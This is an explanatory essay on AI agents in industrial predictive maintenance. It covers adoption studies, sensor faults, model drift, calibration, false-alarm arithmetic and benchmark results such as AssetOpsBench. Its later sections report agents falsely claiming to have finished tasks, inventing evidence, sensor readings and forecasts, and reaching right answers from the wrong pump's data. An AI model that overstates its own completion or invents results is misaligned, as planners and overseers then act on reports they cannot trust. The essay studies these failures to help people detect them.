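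Hitachi also tried a quality-assurance agent with its own staff at Omika Works, where it develops control systems for public infrastructure. According to the results reprinted in Washinmura's *Hitachi Launches AI Agent to Dramatically Streamline Quality Assurance Operations* (2026), searching for past cases took about 90% less time, and writing reports and analysing the causes of defects each took over 80% less. These savings are on individual steps, which may not be the ones that delay a repair. If an engineer spends one hour searching and then waits three days for a part, cutting search time by 90% gets the machine running only 54 minutes sooner.

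### What keeps agents out of production

TechTarget cites an unnamed 2026 qualitative study of industrial AI adoption to support its caution about agents. The description fits *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees. The interviews were about how these companies develop software, so they are limited evidence about running a plant.

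The researchers used a scale from 0, where individuals use AI tools on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. Seven companies had reached Level 1 in their production work, with assistants that help write or explain code. Four were at Level 2, where agents do narrow tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs. Only one was at Level 3, where several agents pass work to one another under human direction. Four of the 12 had more advanced experiments that they hadn't put into regular use.

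Interviewees described four obstacles. The information an agent needed was scattered across separate sources, or there was too much of it to use at once. Models performed poorly on in-house programming languages, hardware and procedures that were rare in their training data. Confidentiality rules often kept data on the company's premises, which meant using smaller, less capable models. Because outputs varied, companies couldn't document the limits of an agent's behaviour as safety work requires. One safety-regulated company's agents could assess malfunctions and produce a table of requirements, but the company couldn't qualify the agents for safety-related use.

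Agents brought gains where someone could check the output. One Level 2 company reported that code-review agents had cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. Every Level 2 company still required a person to verify results, and one required two people for code review. At Level 1, two interviewees found it faster to write complex code from scratch than to check and debug the AI's code. A claimed time saving is therefore not very informative unless it accounts for the time spent checking.

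Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues relied on self-reports and recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. That should have made adoption look more advanced than it is, so the sampling probably doesn't explain the low levels they found. The checking problem may be even harder in plants. A programmer can run code against tests before releasing it, but a planner often can't confirm that a bearing is worn until a technician opens the pump.

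### A fair comparison

To find out what an agent adds, a company would have to compare three groups that receive alerts from the same existing model. In the first, staff look up everything else themselves. In the second, ordinary software with fixed rules looks up the parts, past repairs and planned stops, and drafts a work order when preset conditions hold. In the third, an agent does this work. All three groups need the same cleaned-up data, or the company will attribute the benefits of the cleaning to the agent.

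Suppose staff spend the following time on an alert like P-201's (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Staff time per alert |
|---|---|
| Existing model alone | 90 minutes |
| Existing model with fixed rules | 35 minutes |
| Existing model with agent | 25 minutes, including 15 spent checking the draft |

The total saving splits into two parts:

$$T_{\text{alone}} - T_{\text{agent}} = (T_{\text{alone}} - T_{\text{rules}}) + (T_{\text{rules}} - T_{\text{agent}})$$

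In this example, fixed rules account for 55 of the total saving of 65, and the agent adds the other 10. A company that compared the agent only with the existing model would report a 72% saving, although fixed rules would have achieved most of it. The agent might do much better on unusual alerts, where nobody has written a rule or the useful clue is in a technician's note. It would make sense to report routine and unusual alerts separately, since a plant could then use rules for the routine ones and keep the agent for the unusual ones.

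The company should assign machines to the groups at random, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same months, such as new sensors or a quieter production schedule. The company should count unnecessary jobs, missed faults and unplanned stops as well as staff time. If the agent can suppress alerts, someone has to investigate a random sample of them, because staff won't otherwise see the agent's mistakes.

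Unplanned stops matter most and are the hardest to measure, because they are rare. Let $r$ be the failure rate with the agent divided by the rate with fixed rules. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of failures to expect in the fixed-rules group is roughly:

$$E \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1 + r)}{(1 - r)^2}$$

If the agent prevents a fifth of failures, $r = 0.8$ and $E$ is about 350. If one in ten pumps fails unexpectedly each year, a plant with 100 pumps in each group would see 10 failures a year in that group and need 35 years. At the same failure rate, a programme the size of Shell's could divide its 13,000 machines into three groups and finish in about ten months. A single plant would do better to measure staff time and unnecessary jobs, since it can collect those data from every alert.

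## How errors in existing models reach the agent's recommendation

An agent that starts from an alert usually tries to explain it. If the alert is wrong, the agent can still find a matching fault in the manuals, a similar case in the repair history and a free slot in the schedule. The resulting work order looks like one for a real fault. Agents also make reasoning mistakes, but errors in the alert would reach the work order even if the agent reasoned perfectly.

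Suppose that P-201's bearing is healthy and the cable to its vibration sensor has come loose:

1. The sensor sends a noisy signal, which the historian stores as a vibration of 4.6 millimetres per second.
2. The anomaly model gives a score of 0.87, because the readings differ from normal ones.
3. The wrapper turns the score into "P-201 bearing abnormal".
4. The agent searches old notes about abnormal bearings and proposes outer-ring wear.
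5. The draft work order asks a crew to replace the bearing on day 11.

Each step makes the claim more specific, but none of them adds evidence about the bearing.

### Faulty sensors

The industry analysts whom Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed wanted fewer false alarms, especially from cable and sensor faults. These faults are hard to identify because their signs come and go. A damaged cable can give a clean recording one day and a noisy one the next. A healthy sensor can also give a bad recording if an operator knocks its cable or someone moves a strong magnet past it.

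The researchers tried to classify recordings by finding similar ones and counting keywords in the attached notes. Nearly all the false positives were for cable or sensor faults. When they removed past recordings from the same machine, the predicted faults looked essentially random. They hoped a language model would interpret the notes better than keyword counting, but the random-looking predictions suggest that similarity alone can't reliably tell a bad sensor from a bad bearing on an unfamiliar machine.

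An agent may also skip a sensor check it has available. In one conversation, the agent's stored knowledge included a test for sensor faults based on the highest trend values. The user mentioned another test, based on how much the sensor's bias varies, and the agent ran only that one. It is safer to have ordinary software run every known check before the agent sees the data, because the software doesn't skip any. These checks mostly catch abrupt problems, such as a frozen or missing signal, so a sensor that slowly loses accuracy can pass all of them.

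### Drift and unfamiliar conditions

A model can also be wrong when every sensor works. Model drift is a loss of accuracy as the plant moves away from the conditions in the training data. One cause is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(x)$, such as when P-201 starts to pump warmer water. The other is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome, $P(y \mid x)$, which *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) calls concept drift. For example, if the plant fits a different type of bearing, the same vibration may mean a different amount of wear.

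Many ordinary events can cause concept drift in a plant. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists new process settings, ageing equipment, variable materials, worsening sensors and new operating regimes. The drift can be sudden or gradual, and it can recur, for example with the seasons.

Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, followed one such model at a 660-megawatt thermal power plant. It used six temperatures and two oxygen readings to predict the pressure drop of exhaust gas across an air preheater, which uses the hot gas to warm incoming air. The model explained 98% of the variation in test data from the same January batches as its training data. The researchers set a limit at twice the test error and counted the model as failed when its daily error exceeded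 that limit three times in a row. By that criterion, it failed between 7 and 10 April.

By April, every variable and the correlations between them had shifted. The averaging interval had also changed, from 10 minutes in January to 8 in April. Ashraf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to this, so it is unclear how much of the error came from changes in the plant.

An agent that used this model during those days would have seen a growing gap between the predicted and measured pressure drop. The manuals probably explain how to clear ash from a blocked preheater, but they won't cover an outdated prediction model. The agent would therefore have good support for recommending an unnecessary cleaning.

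Retraining on recent data repaired much of the damage, but the best method depended on how much data the researchers used:

| Method | Error with 5-day batches | Error with 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the last layer | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| Retrain all layers | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Combine several retrained models | 0.056 | 0.065 |

The January test error was about 0.038. Ashraf and colleagues recommend combining several models for the 5-day batches, although retraining only the last layer gave lower errors in their reported results. They also warn that retraining all layers increases the risk that a model loses accuracy under earlier conditions. They tested the updated models on the rest of April, so the results don't show whether the models would still work in another January.

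This was also an easy case for detecting drift, because a sensor measures the pressure drop and the plant can compare it with the prediction at once. Quality predictions often can't be checked until laboratory results arrive. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which deals with iron-ore sintering, notes that many updating methods assume immediate feedback and often fail when results are late and readings noisy. Simple retraining may then fit random fluctuations instead of a real change. A remaining-useful-life prediction can be checked only when the machine fails or someone opens it, so the model could be wrong for months before anyone has evidence.

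A model can also fail outside its training range when the physical relationship hasn't changed, as *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) points out. An agent's advice could cause such a failure. If P-201's agent recommends running the pump more slowly until day 11, and the training data came only from full speed, every later prediction is an extrapolation. Vibration usually falls with speed even if the bearing's condition hasn't improved, so the model may predict a longer life, and the agent may conclude that its advice worked.

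Di Maggio describes two ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. In an ensemble, engineers train several models separately and treat strong disagreement between their predictions as a warning. Bayesian methods estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from noise and how much from a lack of relevant training data. Neither is foolproof, since models trained on the same limited data can give the same wrong answer.

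### From a score to a sentence

If the wrapper reports only "about 20 days remaining" for P-201, the agent does not see the range of 13 to 29 days. If this range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of failure is about 1% before day 11 and about one in three before day 18.

An anomaly score of 0.87 shows only how unusual the readings are. If the wrapper labels it "87% confidence", the agent will report a probability that nobody has measured.

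*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM agent already deployed in maintenance software. Ordinary software summarises meter readings as trends, sudden changes and anomalies, and a language model turns the summaries into an explanation and a label of "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". In a trial on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites, a substantial share received "Not Enough Data". This label is useful because it lets the agent report missing evidence instead of guessing. But the labels don't show how likely a fault is, so a machine with a 30% chance of a fault and one with a 90% chance could both receive "Needs Attention".

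The researchers used another language model to check the agent's statements against the summaries used as evidence, and it classified less than 1% of them as unsupported. This check can detect an invented claim but not an error that was already in the data. For example, if a loose cable leads to the summary "vibration rising", a statement that vibration is rising counts as supported.

A better wrapper would return separate fields. For P-201 they might look like this (the values are invented):

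| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Remaining life | 20 days, 90% range 13 to 29 |
| Sensor checks | Signal present and changing; cable not tested |
| Training range | Speed within range, water temperature above it |
| Last comparison with opened bearings | 14 months ago, 6 bearings |
| Source of vibration signals | One sensor, two filters |

Ordinary software should copy these fields into the draft work order, because a language model may leave some out when it writes a summary. Even with these fields, a check on each variable separately can miss a combination absent from the existing model's training data, such as low speed with high load.

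The range is useful only if engineers have calibrated it, which means checking stated probabilities against what happened. Among predictions with a 90% range, about 90% of the true values should fall inside. Conformal prediction is a common way to build such ranges. Engineers take $n$ past cases that they didn't use for training and calculate the error of each, $r_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$, where $f(x_i)$ is the prediction and $y_i$ the true value. They sort the errors and choose $\hat q$, the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The range for a new case is:

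$$[\,f(x) - \hat q,\; f(x) + \hat q\,]$$

For a 90% range, $\alpha = 0.1$, so with 99 past cases $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. The method works with any prediction model, but its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the past ones, so drift can invalidate it. This basic form also gives every machine a range of the same width, whether the machine is new or almost worn out.

Calibration can fail even on ordinary data if engineers treat related readings as independent. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a monitor that sends a remaining-life prediction to a person if the prediction breaks a physical rule, for example by showing a machine's remaining life going up. They aimed to send at most 5% of predictions made from normal readings. When they set the threshold from individual stretches of data, the monitor sent 14% on one set of simulated aircraft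 engines. Each stretch covered 30 operating cycles and shared 29 with the next, so one odd reading could affect many stretches.

Calibrating on whole engine histories reduced the figure to 2.7% across the full benchmark. For a 5% target, this method needs at least 19 histories from machines similar to those the monitor will be used on. The target is an average, so one machine could still produce many false warnings.

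### How many alerts are real

A detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alerts, because faults are rare. Take an illustrative set of 1,000 pump-weeks, each covering one pump for one week, of which 10 contain a developing fault. The detector has 90% sensitivity, so it catches 9 of the 10. It has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it also flags about 50 of the 990 healthy weeks. Only about 15% of the alerts are real:

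$$\frac{9}{9 + 49.5} \approx 0.15$$

Suppose the agent runs a second, independent check with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 80% of healthy pumps. On average, it confirms 8.1 of the 9 real faults and about 10 of the false alerts. The share of real alerts rises to about 45%, so an alert confirmed by both checks is still slightly more likely to be false than real. The second check also causes the plant to miss roughly one more fault.

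The same calculation is simpler with odds. The odds of a fault start at 10 to 990. Each independent check multiplies them by its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate:

$$\frac{10}{990} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{0.90}{0.20} \approx 0.82$$

Odds of 0.82 to 1 correspond to a probability of 45%. The multiplication is valid only if the checks make their errors independently. If the second check simply repeats whatever the faulty sensor caused in the first, its factor is 1 and the probability stays at 15%. In practice the dependence may be partial. Suppose 60% of the false alerts come from sensor faults that mislead both checks:

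| Checks | Real faults flagged | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Independent second check | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Second check misled by 60% of the false alerts | 8.1 | 33.7 | 19% |
| Second check that always repeats the detector | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The agent could truthfully report "two checks agree" in any of the last three cases.

An agent can easily overlook that two signals come from the same sensor. In the paper-machine data from Löwenmark and colleagues, one sensor can supply both a velocity signal and an envelope signal, which is filtered to bring out the small impacts of a damaged bearing. The database stores the two under separate names. If both are abnormal, the agent may count them as two pieces of evidence, even though one loose cable could explain both. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording in the knowledge graph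 which sensor and cable each signal comes from.

P-201's agent did better by requesting data from a second sensor on the same bearing. The 6-degree rise in the bearing's temperature is also useful evidence, because a loose vibration cable can't cause it. A technician's reading from a handheld instrument would be better still. But the agent can misidentify the cause of a symptom that independent instruments have all measured correctly. For example, bubbles forming in the pumped water would shake both vibration sensors even if the bearing weren't worn.

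The number of false alerts a plant can accept depends on what happens after each one. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors that stop and reset a robot when they predict failure. In one setting, even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would have done net harm if it also interrupted more than about 10% of the good runs. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 9.7% increased costs because it missed some failures and detected others late. The exact limits for robots don't apply to pumps, but a threshold that made sense when an analyst only glanced at each alert may be too low once an agent reserves a bearing every time. Engineers would need to set the threshold again whenever the agent's authority changes.

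### Repairs that hide the failures

Repairing equipment in response to a detector's alerts can make the detector look less accurate than it is. In the example, if the plant repairs all 9 faulty pumps that the detector finds, none of them fails, but the pump with the missed fault does. Someone who later compares alerts with recorded failures would find that the only failure had no alert. The detector would seem to have 0% sensitivity, even though it found 9 of the 10 faults.

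Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. If engineers ignore this effect, it looks like ordinary drift and they respond by retraining. But each new model learns from data that the previous one helped to shape:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

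Here $\theta_t$ is the current model, $D(\theta_t)$ is the data that results from using it, and $\ell$ measures prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable, nearly optimal model. Otherwise, it may never settle.

For example, a plant might retrain P-201's vibration model on records from several years in which it repaired every strongly vibrating pump. In those records, strong vibration rarely leads to failure, so the retrained model may treat it as harmless. If it does, alerts stop, pumps begin to fail, and the next retraining teaches the model to treat strong vibration as a warning again. An agent would pass on each version's predictions with the same confidence.

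Remaining-life data have a related problem. If a crew replaces P-201's bearing on day 11, before it fails, the record shows only that the bearing would have lasted at least 11 days. Statisticians call such a record censored. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that most maintenance datasets are heavily censored and that treating these records as failures, or dropping them, biases the estimates. If engineers enter day 11 as a failure, the next model predicts shorter lives, the plant replaces bearings even earlier, and the model after that is trained on still shorter lives.

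Survival analysis handles this by using a censored record only as evidence that the machine lasted at least that long. Standard methods assume that, given the recorded data, the machines repaired early were no closer to failure than the others. This assumption is often false because planners deliberately choose to repair the machines that look worst. Repairs also change how a machine wears afterwards, and *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) found little or no research that modelled this effect.

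The standard data for testing remaining-life models avoid the problem only by leaving out repairs. They come from the simulated engines that Arunkumar and colleagues used, which NASA ran to failure without maintenance. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out that researchers can't estimate the effect of an overhaul from these data and have to assume it. High accuracy on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that acting on a model's predictions prevents failures.

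### Learning from plants that act on predictions

Prescriptive maintenance tries to predict what each possible action would achieve, so its models have to learn the effects of maintenance. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 4,000 service contracts for industrial equipment. The provider had probably given more maintenance to machines that it expected to fail. A simple model could then associate maintenance with failure, just as someone might associate hospitals with illness because sick people go there.

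Because nobody can observe the same machine under two maintenance schedules, the researchers kept the real machine details but generated the failures with formulas, which let them calculate the best schedule for each machine. An ordinary neural network predicted well when they assigned maintenance at random, but badly when they imitated the provider's real pattern. Under that pattern, its recommendations cost 11% more than the best possible ones. A causal method that adjusted for the pattern reduced this to 7%. Using one schedule for every machine cost 24% more, so tailoring the schedule mattered more here than adjusting for the pattern.

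The adjustment works only if the data include every important reason for past maintenance. If a technician serviced a pump because it sounded wrong but didn't record that reason, the method can't correct for it. Vanderschueren and colleagues note that no test can confirm this assumption, though the people who made the maintenance decisions can judge whether a reason is missing.

Judging a model only on machines that nobody repaired can give misleading results. Medical researchers face the same problem when a warning leads doctors to treat a patient. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that checking only untreated patients can make a model seem to be getting worse when it isn't, because most of those patients had low predicted risk. The bias also changes as doctors come to trust the model more. Valid monitoring is still possible under certain assumptions,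 for example that this bias stays constant over time. A constant bias is unlikely in the first months after a plant adds an agent, when planners may quickly start to accept more of the model's alerts.

Retraining can also cause an anomaly detector to treat failures as normal. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that kept adjusting its alarm threshold as it observed simulated robots. The monitor flagged 29% of failing runs when it adjusted the threshold after every run and 94% when it adjusted only after successful runs, though false alarms rose from 0.5% to 8%. A plant could likewise limit detector updates to data from machines it knows are healthy, but this is difficult because P-201 may run for weeks with a worn bearing before anyone can tell.

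An easy improvement is for technicians to record what they find each time they open a machine. If the detector flagged a bearing and the technician finds wear, the alert counts as correct even though the pump never failed. These records don't show how long the bearing would have lasted, and they don't cover machines that nobody opened.

The most direct remedy is to hold back some repairs at random and see what happens. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) support this with evidence from medicine. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models*, they found that evaluations without data from actual interventions measure nothing meaningful, need strong assumptions or give only a best-case limit. Vanderschueren and colleagues consider random assignment ideal for maintenance, but warn that it may be too expensive or impossible.

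A plant could limit the risk by delaying repairs instead of cancelling them, and only on pumps with a working standby. Even then it would learn slowly. To estimate the 15% share of real alerts to within 5 percentage points, it would need to hold back about 200 repairs:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

At the illustrative alert rate, a plant with 100 pumps that delays one repair in ten would need more than six years. A company with many similar pumps could finish sooner by pooling their results. Neither should delay a repair where a failure could injure someone or release chemicals, so they would have to rely on inspections and independent measurements for that equipment.

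## How reliably agents diagnose faults and plan maintenance

Even when an alert is correct, an agent may read the wrong pump's data, miscount past repairs or report a work order that it never saved. Researchers have tested for such errors mainly in agents that read data and give advice but don't control equipment. Much of this evidence comes from IBM, which sells maintenance software. Public test data is also scarce. Of the 135 industrial datasets that Patel and colleagues reviewed, only one included work orders or other operational context.

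### The AssetOpsBench test

AssetOpsBench tests agents on 141 questions about a data centre's four chillers and two air-handling units. The agents work in a simulated environment with more than 2.3 million real sensor readings, 53 records of how equipment fails and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. The questions are worded in operators' language, so an agent asked about "energy consumption", for example, has to work out that it needs the chiller's power sensor.

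Four specialist agents divide the work:

- The sensor agent lists equipment and fetches readings.
- The failure-mode agent links each way a machine can fail to the sensors that would show it.
- The time-series agent runs forecasting and anomaly-detection models.
- The work-order agent writes code to analyse maintenance records.

Of the 141 questions, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, grades each attempt on whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data, and produced a correct result. The model is given the question, the agent's steps and answer, and a description of the expected response. It grades each attempt five times, and the verdicts are averaged.

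In the latest version, from 2026, agents did much better in the supervisor pattern than in the planner pattern:

| Measure | Supervisor | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | 65% | 38% |
| Tasks completed, Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 46% |
| Best data retrieval by any model | 77% (GPT-4.1) | 57% (Mistral Large) |

With a supervisor, GPT-4.1 retrieved the right data in 77% of tasks but completed only 65%, so in at least 12% of tasks it had the right data and still failed.

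Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, just above GPT-4.1's, when specialists could ask the supervisor for clarification. GPT-4.1 wasn't rerun with the same change, and Maverick was grading its own work, so this doesn't show that Maverick is the better model.

The newest of the seven models on the leaderboard date from spring 2025, so current models may score considerably higher. Patel and colleagues also opened the test to outside users, who submitted more than 300 agents. They set 85 points as the threshold for deployment, and the best scores, from GPT-4.1, were 68.2 for planning and 72.4 for execution.

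An average score also doesn't show whether an agent would complete the same task again. Let $p_i$ be its chance of completing task $i$ on any one attempt. The share of $n$ tasks that it would complete five times in a row is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^5$$

If the average of the $p_i$ is 0.65, this share could be anywhere from 12%, if every $p_i$ is 0.65 ($0.65^5 \approx 0.12$), to 65%, if the agent always completes some tasks and never completes the others. Patel and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind for industry, but their main results are for single attempts.

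### Why scores vary so much

Small models are attractive to plants that have to keep data on site. Under a supervisor, two of the weaker models handled most tasks well but failed at work orders:

| Kind of task | Granite 3.3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Failure modes | 18 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Time series | 19 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Work orders | 2 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

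Zhou and Patel's agent, built specifically for work orders, performed very differently. It completed 72% of 36 chiller tasks with an earlier Granite model of the same size, and 56% with the much larger Mistral Large. The two sets of tasks may differ, but the gap suggests that the software around a model can matter more than the model's size. Many of the failures were ordinary programming errors, such as badly formatted output, mishandled dates and undefined variables. Mistral Large often got stuck repeating the same error.

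The agents' performance also depends on their instructions. When Patel and colleagues removed the worked examples from these instructions, GPT-4.1's completion rate on 65 single-specialist tasks fell from 80% to about 33%, and Granite's fell from about 60% to 3%. In another experiment, they replaced the supervisor and its specialists with one agent that had all the tools and examples. Maverick then completed only 27% of the 141 tasks, less than half its usual rate.

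Results also varied with the equipment. Agents completed 27% of 15 tasks about compressors on metro trains, but nearly all of 42 tasks drawn from a system already in production. A plant can't assume that an agent will perform as well on its pumps as it did on chillers.

### Moving counting and lookup into a database

The knowledge-graph study by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru was based on the idea that many of these failures came from difficulty finding and combining data. To answer "How many events did this chiller have in 2019?", an agent working from documents has to find the right records, read their dates and count them. With the graph, the language model only has to write the query and put the result into words.

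They ran 139 of the benchmark's questions in three ways:

| Method | What the language model does | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a supervisor | Chooses tools, reads data, combines it and answers | 65% |
| Graph with model-written queries | Writes the query and words the answer | 82–83% |
| Graph with hand-written programs | Nothing | 99% |

The gain of about 17 points is probably too large, because the 65% in the table is a judge's task-completion rate, while the graph results come from an automatic pass-or-fail scorer. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru applied the judge's criteria to their own system, using a different judge, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 completed 71% of tasks, a gain of about six points. The graph results also come from a single run.

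The researchers also improved their instructions over three rounds on the same 139 questions, raising the pass rate from 55% to 83%. Some of this gain may not carry over to new questions, but correcting the database's field names was clearly useful. The first version of the instructions had them wrong, and only 30% of failure-mode answers passed, compared with 93% after the correction.

The 99% has a narrower meaning because it comes from programs the researchers wrote for the kinds of question in the benchmark. These programs drew 53 of the 139 answers from built-in knowledge, without searching the graph. They answered in 63 milliseconds on average, compared with roughly 6 to 11 seconds for the model-written queries, but they would need rewriting for a different set of questions.

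Model-written queries did worst on 20 of the questions that need several specialists, passing 40%. Twelve of these require running a forecasting or anomaly-detection model, which a database query can't do. An ordinary relational database might handle the counting and lookup as well as a graph, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru didn't test one.

### Linking failures to sensors

To diagnose a fault, an agent has to know which measurements each kind of failure affects. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) tested LLMs on this with 2,667 multiple-choice questions from FailureSensorIQ, an IBM dataset covering ten types of machine. One question is which sensor is most relevant to a rotor-winding fault in an electric motor, and the answer is current, not oil debris or voltage.

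They compared a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a search method that uses no language model to write answers. The search looks up each option $o$ separately in past questions. It rewards an option for resembling past correct answers and penalises it for resembling past wrong ones:

$$\text{score}(o) = \bar{s}_{+}(o) - 0.75\,\bar{s}_{-}(o)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average similarity to the two closest correct records, and $\bar{s}_{-}$ is the average similarity to the two closest incorrect ones. The search picks the option with the highest score.

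| Method | Original test questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 59% | 27% |
| Search by meaning and keywords | 73% | 29% |
| Qwen without extra training | 55% | 15% |
| Qwen after training on similar questions | 88% | 43% |

Random guessing would score about 28% on the original questions. Searching past questions scored much higher than the untrained language model and was faster. Training Qwen on 2,133 questions gave the best results, but its accuracy fell by half when Damarla and Zhu reworded the questions, shuffled or relabelled the options and added wrong ones. The extra options made the questions harder, which explains part of the fall. But Damarla and Zhu had split the dataset at random, so the training questions probably included many about the same machines and faults as the test questions. The trained model may have learned the form of those questions as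 well as the engineering.

Most methods were also better at identifying an irrelevant sensor than a relevant one. The combined search answered 80% of the irrelevant-sensor questions correctly and 59% of the relevant-sensor questions, which are the kind a technician usually needs answered. Even the trained model's accuracy fell from 99% with two options to 82% with five. A technician looking at P-201 has no list of five possible answers, and Damarla and Zhu tested only one small, older language model, so their results are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform in a plant.

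Hidden, reworded questions are a good way to detect this weakness. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition with 149 registered teams and 11 pairs of tasks. Teams developed their agents on one wording and were then tested on a related question with different wording. The platform in *AssetOpsBench-Live* (2026) also uses hidden tasks, and it gives participants scores and groups of similar failures instead of full records. This makes it harder to tune an agent to particular questions.

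### Six kinds of agent error

A single score doesn't explain why an agent failed, as Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, point out for agents in office IT. For maintenance, it helps to separate six kinds of error, because each needs a different check:

| Error | Example with P-201 | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Forecasts power use when asked about a current fault | Limit the tools for each type of request |
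| Wrong asset or time window | Reads data from P-210, or from last year | Compare the returned name and dates with the request |
| Faulty counting | Reports four past bearing replacements instead of three | Count with a database query |
| Invented evidence | Cites an oil test that nobody did | Require a record number for each fact |
| Unsupported cause | Blames misalignment because vibration rose | Look for evidence that separates the possible causes |
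| False claim to have finished | Says it saved a work order after an error | Look up the record in the work-order system |

Agents may have more trouble using tools correctly than choosing the right ones. When Patel and colleagues added ten unnecessary agents, including one for password problems and another for staff policies, most models' completion scores changed only slightly. But failed tool calls were concentrated in a few tools for reading files and detecting anomalies, and the inputs to those calls were often invalid or made up.

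Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that the failures of agents working from documents included invented equipment names, wrong counts and made-up sensor readings. Exact database queries prevent much of the miscounting, but the language model can still write a query that counts the wrong records, such as all of P-201's work orders instead of only its bearing replacements.

More detailed instructions can also lead an agent to invent a result. Zhou and Patel removed most of their agent's ready-made functions and asked it to predict future work orders. The agent failed to complete the task both with the original request and after they suggested a statistical method. When they described the method in more detail, it invented an answer. This is worse for a maintenance planner than the earlier failures, because an invented forecast could look real. Detailed instructions did help the same agent group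 related work orders correctly, so their effect depends on the task.

An unsupported cause is harder to detect because every fact cited for it may be true. If P-201's vibration has risen and its coupling was realigned eight months ago, misalignment is possible, but so is ordinary bearing wear. The agent needs a measurement that differs between the two, such as the vibration pattern at particular frequencies.

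Agents falsely claim to have finished often enough that these claims need their own check. Patel and colleagues used an automated analysis to look for new kinds of failure in 881 recorded runs, with up to two labels per run. It found 160 cases of poor recovery from errors, 122 of overstated completion and 110 of confusing output. The published figure of 24% for overstated completion corresponds to a share of about 513 total labels. The 122 cases equal about 14% of the 881 runs.

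What counts as finishing a task has to depend on the data. In the benchmark's question about the switched-off chiller, the agent should decline to forecast, but in a similar question that uses data from one week later, it should produce a forecast for the same chiller. An agent that always returns a number or always refuses would get one of the two questions wrong.

### Correct answers from faulty steps

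An agent that confuses pump P-201 with P-210 and reads the wrong vibration history can still correctly diagnose a worn bearing in P-201 if both pumps have one. A test that checks only the answer would count this as a success, although the agent would miss the fault if P-210 were healthy. Similarly, if 80% of the faults in a test are worn bearings, an agent that always gives this diagnosis scores 80% without reading any data.

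The knowledge-graph results suggest that this can affect real scores. With GPT-4.1, the judge rated 71% of tasks as complete but only 51% as having retrieved the right data, so it accepted at least about a fifth of the tasks without correct retrieval. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the low retrieval score to time-series tasks, which require running a forecasting or detection model. Some of these tasks may have valid answers without one, but a planner would want to know whether a forecast came from a forecasting model or from general knowledge.

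To catch this problem, Zhou and Patel checked tasks that a language model had judged complete. They counted a task as unaccomplished if the agent hadn't called the right functions with the right inputs. A plant could automate much of this check by comparing the equipment name and dates in every tool call with those in the request.

Model-based graders make mistakes of their own. Patel and colleagues compared possible judges with four experts on 40 tasks, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

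$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 69% of the time, for a kappa of 0.44. The researchers chose Maverick because it agreed with the experts more often. Maverick's reported kappa was lowest for task completion, the main measure, at 0.62, and highest for data retrieval, at 0.79. Its five repeated verdicts agreed with each other about 97% of the time, but this consistency doesn't show that they were correct.

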